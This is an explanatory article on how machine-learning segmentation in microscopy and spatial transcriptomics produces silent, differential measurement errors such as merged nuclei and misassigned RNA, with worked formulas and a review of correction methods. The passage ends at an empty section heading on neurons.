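# Silent errors when machine learning pipelines perform measurement in laboratory science

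## What is a silent measurement error, and how can an accurate model produce one?

Biologists and materials scientists increasingly use machine learning software as a measuring instrument. The software counts and outlines cells in microscope images, assigns fluorescent or electrical signals to the cells that produced them, and matches X-ray patterns to known materials. Its output goes into a spreadsheet, then a statistical test, and often a published figure. Some groups now use an AI agent for the entire process. The agent is a language model that plans the analysis, writes and runs the code, and reports the result.

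In imaging, most of this work rests on segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to which object, such as a cell or a nucleus. Caicedo, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Nucleus segmentation across imaging experiments*, note that finding the nuclei is often the first step in taking measurements from a biological image, and that researchers had to select and configure a program for every experiment. They describe the 2018 Data Science Bowl, a public competition in which 3,891 teams tried to build one method that would work on any two-dimensional light microscope image of stained nuclei without anyone adjusting the settings. The best entries succeeded across many kinds of image, which spared laboratories a lot of tedious work but also removed the step at which somebody used to look closely at the images.

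A silent error is a wrong but plausible result from a pipeline that finishes normally and raises no warning. A crash is not a silent error, because it produces no result. One published method counted 45,018 nuclei in a piece of tissue that holds 577, but that error is not silent either, because anyone who sees the count will reject it. Silent errors also differ from fraud, in which someone knows the result is false. They can occur even when everyone is acting in good faith and the images, code and statistics are all open to inspection.

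Random noise takes a little more care to set apart. Suppose a researcher photographs many fields of view (small patches of the dish) and averages the counts. Then

measured average = true value + systematic error + random error.

The random part of the error raises the measured values in some fields and lowers them in others. Its typical size in the average is σ/√n, where σ is the spread between fields and n is the number of fields, so imaging four times as many fields halves it. A systematic error shifts results in one direction and does not shrink as more data are collected. The usual confidence interval describes only the random part, so it can be very narrow and still be centered on the wrong value.

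### From the microscope to the statistics

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug kills cells. They grow cells in dishes, add the drug to half of the dishes, stain the DNA with a fluorescent dye so that the nuclei glow, and photograph everything. *A biologist's guide to planning and performing quantitative bioimaging experiments* (Senft, Diaz-Rohrer and colleagues, 2023) divides such work into sample preparation, image acquisition, image analysis and interpretation, and stresses that a decision at one stage limits what is possible at the next. Errors at one stage also carry over into the next.

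Measurement errors can begin with the image itself. Strong light harms living cells and bleaches some dyes, so microscopists dim it, which makes the image grainier. A wider aperture collects more light but blurs the image. Very large samples take so long to image at full resolution that people scan them coarsely. In *Cellpose3*, Stringer and Pachitariu (2025) describe all three compromises and report that Cellpose, a widely used segmentation program they develop, does not work well out of the box on images degraded in these ways, probably because its training images included very few noisy ones. In the drug experiment, the concern is that images of the two groups of dishes may not be equally degraded. For example, a drug that makes cells round up can lift part of each nucleus out of focus.

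The next step is clean-up, in which software removes noise, evens out the background or sharpens edges. The result usually looks better but may not be easier to measure. When Stringer and Pachitariu trained a denoising network in the standard way, by penalizing every difference from the pixel values of a clean image, it restored image quality but sometimes removed or blurred the boundaries between cells. Two established denoising methods, Noise2Void and Noise2Self, raised segmentation accuracy overall across 68 test images but lowered it on some of them. Stringer and Pachitariu therefore trained their own denoiser partly on how well a fixed segmentation network performed on its output, which kept the boundaries clearer.

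Most current tools find the nuclei with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set using examples. Developers collect images together with their ground truth, the reference answer used to train or score a model. Here the ground truth is a set of outlines, often drawn by hand, that contain some mistakes. The network turns an image into a set of values for every pixel, which are meaningless at first. A loss function expresses the disagreement between these values and the ground truth as a single number. The training procedure calculates how each weight would have to change to lower that number, shifts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over many images. The developers then freeze the weights. *Avoiding a replication crisis in deep-learning-based bioimage analysis* (Laine, Arganda-Carreras and colleagues, 2021) puts the training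 time at minutes to weeks, and the time to apply the finished model to new images at seconds to minutes.

A network of this kind returns an answer for any image of the right format, including images that look nothing like its training examples. Such a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Laine and colleagues warn that a model will perform reliably only on images similar to its training images, which can mean a similar microscope, stain and noise level. They add that bad results are often difficult to detect without examining the output in detail. Stringer and Pachitariu tested several algorithms on kinds of images that were absent from training and found that generalization was "very limited" for all of them. A drug experiment may cause distribution shift by design, because the untreated cells look like those in the training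 images and the drug is meant to change the cells.

Segmentation typically goes wrong by merging several objects into one (under-segmentation) or splitting one object into several (over-segmentation). Neither is rare, even in careful work. For *Highly multiplexed immunofluorescence images and single-cell data of immune markers*, three people checked random samples of 500 cells from each of four tissues. They judged 86% to 90% of the cells correct and found that 5% to 9% were merged in the three lung samples.

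The simplest method shows most clearly why nuclei merge so easily. It labels each pixel "nucleus" or "background" and then treats every connected patch of nucleus pixels as one object. Schmidt, Weigert and colleagues (2018), in *Cell Detection with Star-convex Polygons*, point out that in a crowded image a few mislabelled pixels are enough to fuse two neighbours. The two cells are then counted as one, although the share of pixels labelled correctly barely changes.

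Their own program, StarDist, avoids the grouping step. Its network outputs two things for every pixel: an object probability, which is highest near the middle of a nucleus, and the distances from that pixel to the edge of the nucleus along 32 evenly spaced directions. Joining the 32 end points gives a polygon. The many pixels in each nucleus produce nearly identical polygons, so the program keeps the most probable one and deletes the others that overlap it substantially. On real fluorescence images from the Data Science Bowl, StarDist scored 0.86 at a lenient matching threshold, against 0.67 for the simple pixel method. The score is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false detections. Schmidt and colleagues add that StarDist makes its mistakes "gracefully", either omitting a cell or drawing "at least a plausible cell shape", whereas competing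 methods sometimes drew shapes with holes or ridges. This is an advantage for many uses, but it makes errors harder to catch by eye, because a smooth outline around the wrong thing has no visible defect to alert the viewer.

Cellpose works differently, as *Omnipose*, a paper on segmenting bacteria, explains. For each pixel, the network predicts an arrow and the probability that the pixel lies inside a cell. The arrows used in training come from a simulation of heat spreading from the middle of each cell, and they point back towards the source. To segment a new image, the program moves each cell pixel along the arrows in small steps and groups pixels that gather at the same spot into one cell. If the arrows in two touching nuclei lead to the same spot, the program merges the nuclei into one object, again with a tidy outline.

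These programs also change between versions. Cellpose's notes for version 4.2, from June 2026, describe an updated model that "predicts fewer spurious masks in low-contrast regions" (a mask is the set of pixels assigned to one object). Cellpose's *Models* documentation page still offers the original model from April 2025 alongside the new one. A laboratory with dim images may therefore get different counts from the same files, depending on which model its script names.

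Once the program has outlined the objects in an image, most pipelines discard those that look too small to be real. The program then counts the rest and usually measures each one's area, brightness and roundness, writing one row per cell, a step called feature extraction. Sometimes a size filter is clearly needed. In *MorphoNet 2.0*, an off-the-shelf Cellpose model found 1,187 cells in a three-dimensional image of a starfish, 939 of them smaller than 1,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and a size filter reduced the count to 211. A histogram with two separate humps had revealed the problem. But a filter can also remove real cells. *Characterization of epithelial cells, connective tissue cells and immune cells*, a study of human airway tissue, excluded areas under 40 square micrometres as flawed detections. This also removed nuclei that the tissue slice had only grazed, which may have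 biased the sample towards larger nuclei. If a drug shrinks nuclei, a fixed size limit removes more cells from the treated dishes than from the untreated ones.

A standard statistical test, run at the end of the analysis, compares the difference between the groups with the scatter within them. It does not check whether the software measured both groups equally well. Somebody has to raise that question separately, and Senft and colleagues include it in their checklist for planning an experiment.

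### The count that a detector reports

To see how much damage is possible, it helps to write the count as a formula. The usual way to score a segmentation begins with intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of a predicted and a reference outline divided by their combined area. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Jain, Shao and Hecht (2025), in *Automated detection of potential artifacts in machine learning based bio-image segmentation*, give the standard definitions. If the IoU reaches a chosen threshold, the predicted object is a true positive (TP). A predicted object without a match is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a match is a false negative (FN), or miss. Two ratios follow:

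recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that are found

precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of found objects that are real

Let N be the true number of nuclei and D the number the detector reports. Every real nucleus is either a hit or a miss, so N = TP + FN, and the number of hits is N × recall. Every reported object is either a hit or a false alarm, so D = TP + FP, and the number of hits is also D × precision. Both expressions describe the same hits. Setting them equal and solving for D gives

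D = N × recall / precision.

Misses lower the count and false alarms raise it, so they cancel when recall equals precision. The count is then exactly right, even if the detector makes many errors of both kinds.

Suppose now that the drug makes the cells crowd together without changing their number, so control and treated fields both hold 100. The software handles the control images well but begins to merge neighbouring cells in the treated ones.

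| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclei present (N) | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Correct detections | 95 | 80 |
| Missed nuclei | 5 | 20 |
| False detections | 5 | 3.3 |
| Reported count (D) | 100 | 83.3 |

The study reports that the drug eliminated 17% of the cells. No cell was lost.

More data make this worse. Suppose counts vary between fields with a standard deviation of 10. With 10 fields per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 17 ± 9 cells, which already excludes zero. With 100 fields it is about 17 ± 3, and with 1,000 fields about 17 ± 1. A careful researcher who responds to doubts by imaging ten times as many fields will become more certain of a loss that did not happen. An audit sample, a random subset of results that someone checks by a more trustworthy method such as counting by hand, would expose the mistake.

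The model's accuracy would not have looked alarming either. In the example, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 0.95 for the control images and 0.87 for the treated ones. Laine and colleagues mention IoU and F1 scores of 0.8 and above as the kind of good agreement that segmentation can reach, and both groups exceed 0.8. The model can fairly be called accurate, but its errors differ in size and direction between the two groups, and the false result comes entirely from that difference.

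Other measurements in the spreadsheet might support the false finding. If merging explains the 15 additional misses in the treated field, then about 15 of the 83 reported objects are pairs of nuclei. Each pair has about twice the normal area and amount of DNA stain, so it looks like the nucleus of a cell that has copied its DNA but not yet divided. The researcher would see fewer nuclei, including a group of large ones with double the DNA, and could reasonably conclude that the drug blocks cell division.

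Evaluators score merged objects in different ways. *An automatic method for robust and fast cell detection* counts one cell per merged object as found and the rest as missed. Under a stricter IoU rule, an outline around two equal nuclei has an IoU of only about 0.5 with each, so it matches neither if the threshold is higher. If 20 of the 100 nuclei in a field have fused into 10 pairs, the program reports 90 objects. The lenient rule then gives a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 1.00, while the strict rule gives 0.80 and 0.89. Recall divided by precision is 0.90 in both cases, so the formula returns 90 under either rule. The error in a count therefore depends on the ratio of recall to precision, and recall alone can mislead.

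### Uniform and differential error

Write b for the bias factor, recall divided by precision. The reported ratio of treated to control cells is then

D(treated) / D(control) = [N(treated) / N(control)] × [b(treated) / b(control)].

If b is the same in both groups, it cancels out of the ratio of their counts, so even an inaccurate program can measure the relative change correctly. With b = 0.80 in both groups, a program reports 80 cells when 100 control cells are present and 56 when 70 treated cells are present. Both counts are too low, and the difference between them shrinks from 30 cells to 24, but 56/80 is still 0.70, so the claim that the drug removed 30% of the cells is still correct.

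A differential error is a systematic error whose size differs between the conditions being compared, so it does not cancel in the comparison. In the crowding example, b is 1.00 for the control and 0.83 for the treated cells, which accounts for the entire 17% difference. The same factor can also hide a real effect. If the drug had raised the number of cells from 100 to 120, the software would have reported 100 in both groups, and the study would have found no effect.

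A program that behaves identically on treated and control images can still bias the comparison between them. Suppose every field contains 10 specks of debris that the program counts as nuclei, and recall is 0.90 throughout. A control field with 100 nuclei then gives a count of 90 + 10 = 100, and a treated field with 50 nuclei gives 45 + 10 = 55. The measured ratio is 0.55 instead of the true 0.50, because the 10 false nuclei make up a larger share of the count in the treated field.

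Crowding is a likely cause of differential error, and recent measurements support this. *Segmentation Methodologies for the Construction of Hyperspectral Cell Nuclei Databases in Histopathology* (Rosa-Olmeda, Hiller-Vallina and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of segmenting nuclei in human brain tissue, using six test images in which pathologists had marked every nucleus. One method was a network that used only the ordinary colour image, not the hyperspectral one, which records many wavelengths per pixel. This network had the best pixel score of the three, a Dice coefficient (an overlap measure closely related to IoU) of 79%. It undercounted nuclei by 4% to 8% in the three images of healthy tissue, and by 28% to 33% in the three tumour images, where nuclei lie much closer together. The tumour undercount arose because the network merged neighbouring nuclei, even though its training had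 included a separate "border" class meant to keep them apart.

In total, the pathologists marked 8,192 nuclei in the tumour images and 1,551 in the healthy ones, a ratio of 5.3. The network found 5,641 and 1,461, a ratio of 3.9. Using the network to measure how much denser tumour tissue is would therefore give an answer about a quarter too low. A second network, which used all the wavelengths, had a lower Dice coefficient, 73%, but its counts were much better, averaging 4% below the truth, though it still undercounted one tumour image by 17%. The exact percentages would surely change with more than six images, but the gap between the two tissues is wide and appears in every image.

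The third method in that comparison, which classified each pixel by its spectrum alone, produced the count of 45,018 nuclei mentioned earlier. On one tumour image, the same method counted 1,358 nuclei where there were 2,769. That is about half the true number, but it does not look absurd. Whether an error is silent therefore depends partly on the image and on what the person reading the number expects.

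Silent measurement errors can also occur without deep learning. Lauring, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *New software for automated cilia detection in cells (ACDC)*, built a program from conventional brightness thresholds and shape rules. It counts nuclei and cilia (small rods that stick out of many cells) and reports the percentage of cells that have a cilium. The program missed 1% of the nuclei and added 4.5% false ones in sparse images, which had about 10 nuclei each. In dense images, with about 40 nuclei each, it added no false nuclei but missed 12% of the real ones. Lauring and colleagues attribute these misses to overlapping nuclei that the program sometimes treated as one.

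The software detected cilia accurately at both densities, so the error came from its count of nuclei, the denominator of the percentage. In the dense images, people found cilia on 39% of the cells and the software on 45%. The software detected only 88% of the nuclei, and dividing 39% by 0.88 gives 44%, so the undercount explains nearly the whole difference. In the sparse images the two methods agreed, at 59% by hand and 58% by software. The automated analysis therefore reduced a real drop of 20 percentage points between sparse and dense cultures to 13. The percentages varied by 12 to 17 points from image to image, so a shift of 6 points would be hard to notice. Lauring and colleagues noticed it because they had analysed the same images by hand, and they advise against using extremely crowded images.

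### Correct totals, wrong cells

In the crowding example, the program correctly reported 100 nuclei in the control group, but it missed five real nuclei and counted five objects that were not nuclei. These errors cancel out in the total. However, modern imaging studies usually also measure the size, shape and protein content of each cell, and in that table five rows describe debris and five real cells have no row. If recall and precision were both 0.70, the count would still be 100, but 30 of the 100 rows would describe objects that are not nuclei.

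Poor images alone can produce this sort of cancellation. In *Non-invasive single-cell morphometry in living bacterial biofilms*, accuracy fell sharply once the signal-to-background ratio dropped below 1.7. The networks identified random patterns in the background as cells, which raises the count. The step that turned their output into objects also merged several bacteria into one, which lowers it. How nearly these errors balance in a given image is a matter of luck, so a total that agrees with a hand count is little evidence that the individual cells were identified correctly.

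In *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data*, Miao, Surguladze and colleagues (2026) found a clear example of a silent measurement error in images of human lung cancer cells. CellSAM, one of the general-purpose segmentation models they tested, produced about as many masks as the human experts had drawn, but its masks were much smaller on average. Inspection showed that many covered only part of a cell. A study using these masks would have counted the cells about right but recorded them as far smaller than they were.

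Errors in size can also be differential. In the same study, an older Cellpose model, cyto3, often outlined little more than the nucleus instead of the whole cell, and it did much worse on images with weak staining or a bright background than on clear ones. With cyto3, a treatment that only weakened the stain could make cells appear to shrink. The newer models still performed well on images with weak staining or a bright background.

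These faults carry over into conclusions about biology. Miao and colleagues also ran six segmentation models on eight images of human intestine with more than 40 protein stains, averaged each stain within each mask, and used an algorithm to cluster the cells into groups, which people then labelled as cell types. Although the tissue and clustering settings stayed the same, the number of groups differed between models, with CellSAM giving the most and Cellpose cyto3 the fewest, and the groups often contained a mixture of cell types. Misattribution, the assignment of one cell's signal to another cell, can produce such mixtures. A mask that spills over a boundary picks up the neighbour's proteins, and the table then lists a cell with a combination of markers that no cell in the tissue has.

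## What happens when a signal is assigned to the wrong cell?

Misattribution does the most harm in studies of how a cell's surroundings affect it, because the stray signal comes from those same surroundings. Researchers have found that results changed when they reanalyzed their data to account for misattribution, both in spatial transcriptomics, which maps RNA molecules in slices of tissue, and in calcium imaging, which films the activity of neurons.

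### Foreign RNA in tissue maps

A cell copies its active genes into RNA molecules called transcripts, so counting each gene's transcripts indicates what the cell is doing. Single-cell RNA sequencing, the established method, breaks the tissue apart and reads the cells separately, which loses their original positions. Imaging-based spatial transcriptomics keeps the tissue whole. Fluorescent probes bind to the transcripts of several hundred or several thousand chosen genes, and a microscope records each molecule as a dot with coordinates. The main commercial instruments are Xenium, MERSCOPE and CosMx. Software outlines the cells, often with a version of Cellpose, and assigns each dot to the cell whose outline contains it. This produces a table of transcript counts with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

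An RNA dot that falls on the wrong side of a cell outline is counted in the wrong cell's row of the data table. Better outlines would prevent only some of these errors. Ishaque, Kharchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Challenge of Cell Segmentation in Spatially Resolved Transcriptomics* that RNA can drift before imaging, that the optics can misplace a dot, and that cells in a tissue slice often lie partly on top of one another. Even a perfect two-dimensional outline can therefore enclose molecules from the cell above or below.

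Suppose a researcher compares T cells (a type of immune cell) inside a tumour with T cells elsewhere in the same slice. Let c be the share of a T cell's recorded molecules that really came from its neighbours. If the counts are scaled so that every cell has the same total, then for any gene

measured count = (1 − c) × own count + c × neighbours' count.

Suppose c is 10% in both places and T cells do not express a particular gene. Tumour cells each carry 20 copies of its transcript, and the T cells' neighbours outside the tumour each carry 1. T cells in the tumour then appear to carry 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 copies, and those outside appear to carry 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. In the analysis, T cells therefore falsely appear to increase their expression of this gene twentyfold when they enter a tumour.

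The software performed equally well in both places, but different material leaked into the cells in each. A uniform fault therefore produced a differential error, as it did when specks of debris inflated every cell count by the same amount. Better segmentation makes the false transcripts rarer but leaves the ratio between the two places unchanged. If c falls from 10% to 1%, the counts become 0.2 and 0.01, and their ratio is still 20, because c cancels out. The difference then takes more cells to reach statistical significance, but not many. With 100 T cells in each place, the researcher would expect about 20 stray molecules against 1. A split at least that lopsided would arise by chance only about once in 50,000 tries, and these instruments routinely record hundreds of thousands of cells.

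Genes that T cells really do express are much less affected:

| Copies the T cell makes | Measured in the tumour | Measured elsewhere | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 47.0 | 45.1 | 1.04 |

Researchers tend to start with the genes that differ most between groups, so they would look first at the genes that the T cells do not express. A specialist would be suspicious if a T cell appeared to express a well-known tumour gene. Specialists have weaker expectations about most genes, so they could mistake the error for unusual immune cell behaviour inside a tumour, which is the kind of discovery researchers use these instruments to make.

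### How much RNA ends up in the wrong cell

A contamination rate of 10% is plausible. For *MisTIC* (2025), Yang, DePasquale and colleagues searched lung tumour tissue imaged on Xenium and MERSCOPE for genes in cells that should not express them. They found *CD3E*, a T cell gene, in 35.4% of B cells, and *EPCAM*, which marks tumour cells there, in 29.5% of macrophages. They then used the five most selective genes for each cell type to calculate the share of each cell's transcripts that belonged to another type. Depending on the type, 47.0% to 73.4% of B cells, T cells, fibroblasts and macrophages had more than 5% foreign transcripts. In dissociated lung tumour cells, which have no neighbours when they are read, the range was 3.0% to 10.3%. Heavy contamination was rare, and at most 2.9% of cells of any of the four types had 25% or more foreign transcripts.

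The dissociated cells came from other patients and were measured with another technique, which could explain part of the gap. The spatial pattern is harder to explain by these differences. Most of the foreign transcripts in B cells were T cell transcripts, and B and T cells are often close together in tumours. The foreign transcripts in T cells came mostly from fibroblasts and macrophages. Yang and colleagues also measured the distance from each cell to the nearest cell of a different type, up to 20 micrometres. Contamination fell as this distance grew and was close to zero for well-separated cells.

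These exchanges affect some cells more than others, because some contain far more RNA. In a MERSCOPE lung cancer dataset that Jones, Elz and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Cell Simulation as Cell Segmentation*, the median tumour cell had 291 assigned transcripts and the median T cell had 81. If two such cells each swap a tenth of their transcripts, the T cell loses 8 and gains 29, so 29% of the transcripts now assigned to it came from the tumour cell. Only 3% of those assigned to the tumour cell came from the T cell. Software that labels cells by their transcripts will still label the tumour cell correctly, but it may well mislabel the T cell.

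This appears to have happened on a large scale in that dataset. Jones and colleagues used only the molecules inside the nuclei as a reference, because nuclei are easier to outline than whole cells and so give more reliable, though incomplete, assignments. Compared with this reference, the whole-cell outlines supplied with the data reduced the proportions of T cells and neutrophils (another immune cell) by nearly half. Many neutrophils were labelled as tumour cells, and many T cells at the tumour's edge were labelled as fibroblasts or as cells of the blood vessel lining. Researchers have proposed using the number of neutrophils in a tumour to predict whether immunotherapy will work, so a laboratory that used the supplied outlines without checking them could have based a clinically relevant conclusion on about half the neutrophils.

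Jones and colleagues argue that misassigned signals would be tolerable if they were scattered at random, but that they cause problems because the errors are linked to location. The usual statistical tests for RNA counts allow for missed molecules and extra variation between cells, but Jones and colleagues write that these tests "have no concept of noise from mis-segmentation". Spatial transcriptomics is used largely to relate a cell's gene expression to its location, and misassigned signals create false relations of that kind.

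### What reanalysis found

Mitchel, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Impact and correction of segmentation errors in spatial transcriptomics*, reanalyzed existing data from several tissues and instruments to see how much segmentation errors affected the results. They concluded that these errors "currently confound most downstream analysis of cellular state", and that misassigned molecules frequently dominated the findings. The preprint, *Impact of Segmentation Errors in Analysis of Spatial Transcriptomics Data*, described these molecules as often dominating "the set of top hits", as expected from the arithmetic in the T cell example.

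Mitchel and colleagues name three analyses that go wrong. The first is differential expression, which compares gene activity between groups of cells, as in the T cell example. The second tests whether a cell's gene activity depends on its neighbours. Spillover produces a positive result even when the cells do not affect each other, since a T cell beside a macrophage will contain some macrophage transcripts. The third looks for ligand-receptor interactions, in which one cell makes a signalling molecule (the ligand) and a nearby cell makes the receptor that detects it. If receptor transcripts leak from one cell into the next, the analyst may infer signalling to a cell that does not make the receptor.

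"Most" here refers to types of analysis in the data they reanalysed, not to published findings that turned out to be false. Mitchel and colleagues propose their own remedy, which gives them some interest in showing that the problem is severe, but the teams behind MisTIC and the nuclear comparison developed rival remedies and reached much the same conclusion from other data. Danaher, writing for Bruker, which sells CosMx, also agrees in *The impact of segmentation error on differential expression analyses* (2024). He calls segmentation "always imperfect" and considers the resulting contamination a largely ignorable nuisance for many purposes, but a reliable source of confounding for differential expression.

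### Removing the foreign molecules

The remedy that Mitchel and colleagues propose, CellAdmix, relies on the fact that stray molecules rarely arrive alone. If a T cell's outline has taken a bite out of the tumour cell next door, the foreign transcripts will sit together in one corner, among other tumour transcripts. The method therefore looks at the local neighbourhood of each molecule, meaning the mix of genes found immediately around it. One can picture these neighbourhoods as a very large table X, with a row for every molecule and a column for every gene. Matrix factorisation approximates that table as the product of two much smaller ones,

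X ≈ W × H.

Each row of H is a recurring mixture of genes, such as one typical of T cells or of tumour cells. Each row of W gives the amount of every mixture around one molecule. When a patch inside a T cell's outline is mostly the tumour mixture, the molecules in it are probably foreign, and the software can remove them before the analysis. Mitchel and colleagues liken this to single-cell sequencing, where analysts routinely discard "doublets", readings from two cells stuck together.

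Jones and colleagues redrew the cells instead. Their program, Proseg, starts from the stained nuclei and divides the tissue into small cubes, each assigned to a cell or to the background. It repeatedly proposes changing one cube's assignment to match an adjacent cube's, and checks whether the change makes the observed positions of the transcripts more or less probable under a statistical model of gene expression. It accepts changes that raise the probability and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck on a poor set of boundaries. Proseg can also propose that a transcript has drifted and move it a short way back.

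Jones and colleagues had no true outlines to compare against, so they used an indirect test. They listed pairs of genes that appeared together in the same cell at least 1.5 times as often after the software expanded each nucleus outwards by a fixed distance as before. Most such pairs presumably come from neighbouring cells. Proseg produced fewer of them than the deep learning outlines did, and fewer than Baysor and Bering, two other programs that use transcripts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the pairs may be genuine, because certain transcripts stay outside the nucleus.

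A program that draws boundaries to suit the transcripts can also cheat. It could give a cell any contorted shape that collects a tidy set of genes, a risk that Jones and colleagues call "cellular gerrymandering" and try to limit by restraining the cells' surface area. Baysor seems to achieve its tidy cells partly by inventing new ones. In the MERSCOPE data it reported 230,000 more cells than Proseg, an increase of 62%. On eight CosMx lung cancer samples, the disagreement was enormous:

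| Program | Cells reported |
|---|---|
| Bering | 131,000 |
| Proseg | about 700,000 |
| Supplied Cellpose outlines | 783,000 |
| Baysor | nearly 4 million |

Jones and colleagues judge that Bering merged far too many cells and that Baysor split far too many. They are assessing methods that compete with their own, but both extremes are hard to believe because a conventional segmentation of the same images differs so much from each.

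Another family of tools keeps the cell outlines and reconsiders which cell each transcript belongs to. MisTIC calculates the probability that a transcript belongs to a neighbouring cell, based on how close it lies to that cell, how unusual the gene would be for the cell it is currently assigned to, and how strongly the neighbours express it. *Using transcripts to refine image based cell segmentation with FastReseg* (Wu, Beechem and Danaher, 2025) describes a tool with a similar purpose, which scores how well each transcript fits its cell and moves groups of transcripts that fit poorly. ResolVI subtracts an estimate of the contamination from each cell's totals without moving individual transcripts.

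Yang and colleagues compared MisTIC, ResolVI and FastReseg on simulated data. They took real tumour cells from the core of a liver cancer, where contamination hardly matters because the neighbours are also tumour cells, and placed them beside artificial non-tumour cells. They then added up to 30 foreign transcripts near the edges of each tumour cell. MisTIC restored the tumour cells almost to their original state, ResolVI removed a significant part of the contamination, and FastReseg left the data nearly unchanged.

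That ranking deserves some caution. The simulation placed foreign transcripts near cell borders and drew them from genes typical of the neighbouring types, and MisTIC relies on these same clues. Ishaque and colleagues warn that simulations tend to favour methods built on similar assumptions. MisTIC also learns from cell type labels, which someone must first assign using the contaminated data. It favours reassignments that make the labelled groups easier to tell apart, so a T cell wrongly labelled as a fibroblast could end up with a profile more like a fibroblast's.

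### Allowing for contamination in the statistics

Analysts can also leave every molecule assigned to its original cell and change the statistical model. *Single-cell Spatial Transcriptional Profiling Uncovers Heterogeneous Cellular Responses to Pathogenic Tau*, a study of mouse brains, uses this approach. For each cell and each gene, the analysts summed the gene's expression in cells of other types within 50 micrometres, giving nearer cells more weight. They added this sum to the model as an explanatory variable. If a gene looks more active in one region only because neighbouring cells there express it more, this variable should account for the difference.

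The adjustment works best when neighbourhoods vary within each region. In the T cell example, some T cells in the tumour would need to have few tumour cells beside them. If every T cell in the tumour is surrounded by tumour cells and no T cell elsewhere is, being in the tumour and having neighbours that express the gene are nearly the same variable, and no model can separate their effects on the count. The adjustment can also hide a real effect, for instance when T cells and their neighbours switch on the same gene in response to the same inflammation.

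Danaher, Hasle and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Single cell spatial transcriptomic profiling of childhood-onset lupus nephritis reveals complex interactions*, a CosMx study of 447,892 cells from children's kidneys. Immune cells in different parts of an inflamed kidney pick up false signals from different genes, so the team filtered out genes prone to contamination and included a contamination term in their model. An earlier dataset, made from dissociated kidney cells rather than images, also supports their comparison of macrophages inside and outside the glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. The 15 genes most elevated in macrophages inside the glomeruli were also elevated in two of that dataset's macrophage groups, an inflammatory group and one that engulfs debris.

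A misplaced cell outline can't explain those genes in macrophages that have been separated from their tissue. The earlier data don't show where in the kidney the cells came from, so they support only half of the claim, but that half is the more vulnerable to misattribution. The broad map of cell types is even more reliable. Jones and colleagues could identify the same major types in the MERSCOPE data whichever segmentation they used, although some were much more ambiguous than others and the proportions changed. Comparing one cell type in two surroundings requires much more protection against misattribution than mapping the main types.

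Researchers cannot confirm that a correction method has removed only errors. Ishaque and colleagues, whose lead authors include Kharchenko, the senior author of the Mitchel study, write that existing tools reduce contamination without fully resolving it. They note that there is no gold standard, because nobody knows the true expression of every gene in a cell within intact tissue. Laboratories can place dissociated cells on a slide in a single layer, which makes the correct outlines easy to establish, but then the cells no longer overlap as they do in tissue. Many correction tools use dissociated cells to judge which genes belong in which cells, but those reference cells usually come from other samples and may lack whole cell populations. A tool that relies too heavily on them will delete the unusual expression that a researcher hoped to find.

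### Mixed proteins and doubtful cell types

Multiplexed tissue imaging, which stains one slice for dozens of proteins, is open to the same error. *Effects of segmentation errors on downstream-analysis in highly-multiplexed tissue imaging* (Bruhns, Schleicher and colleagues, 2025) examines how much badly placed cell outlines matter when everything else stays the same. Bruhns and colleagues started with 234,958 outlined cells from the liver of one cancer patient, stained for 36 membrane proteins and a nuclear marker. They used a program to shift, rotate, stretch and skew each outline slightly at random. They tuned the changes to produce F1 scores of 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 against the original outlines, then repeated the rest of the analysis on the altered ones.

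The altered data passed the obvious checks. The outlines looked natural, and the cells' areas and the correlations between proteins barely changed. A classifier that Bruhns and colleagues trained to distinguish the original measurements from the altered ones did only slightly better than guessing. But analysts sort cells into types by finding which cells have the most similar protein measurements, and each cell's closest matches changed markedly as the outlines got worse. Two common clustering algorithms, k-means and Leiden, grouped the cells less and less consistently, and a method that assigns named cell types began to confuse closely related ones.

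This explains how a dataset can look normal in every summary plot and still contain many mislabelled cells. The simulation probably understates the effect of segmentation errors in real tissue. Bruhns and colleagues filtered out wrongly merged cells, so they tested misplaced boundaries but not merged neighbours. Their program also disturbed outlines in the same random way everywhere, while real errors concentrate where cells are crowded. However, the original outlines, which served as the reference, came from commercial software with manual curation, so they contained some errors too.

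Merged cells can be mistaken for a new cell type. *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a 2026 review of spatial proteomics by Haque, Shatabda and colleagues, reports that an analysis of pancreatic islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells, including the insulin-making beta cells) identified "transitional" beta cells, but that manual inspection then showed 94% of these to be several cells merged into one. The review cites *Strategies for Accurate Cell Type Identification in CODEX Multiplexed Imaging Data* (Hickey, Tan and colleagues, 2021).

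Hickey and colleagues studied four pieces of one donor's colon, not the pancreas, and their paper contains no islets, beta cells or figure of 94%. The story has no other evident source, so we cannot tell whether anyone published transitional beta cells as a discovery, or whether the episode happened at all. The mechanism is plausible, but the 94% figure should not be used as evidence until someone finds the original source.

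The colon study contains a well-documented case of misattribution. Hickey and colleagues labelled about 130,000 cells by "hand gating", in which an expert sets brightness limits for two proteins at a time and sorts the cells step by step. The field often treats this as the gold standard. When they compared it with 20 combinations of automated methods, the automated methods found five to ten times as many endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The cells that hand gating missed lay right beside the epithelium, the sheet of cells that lines the gut. Signal from cytokeratin, a protein that marks epithelium, had spilled into their outlines. The expert's first step put every cell with cytokeratin signal in the epithelial group, so the vessel markers on those cells were not considered.

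Only 2% of the cells with cytokeratin also carried the vessel markers, which is a small error relative to the number of epithelial cells but a very large one for a rare cell type. Hickey and colleagues noticed the error because the endothelial scores stayed low even when they compared only broad categories. They then checked where the disputed cells were, and replaced the hand-gated labels with a new standard made by splitting the data into 90 clusters and inspecting each cluster on the images.

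### Borrowed activity in neurons

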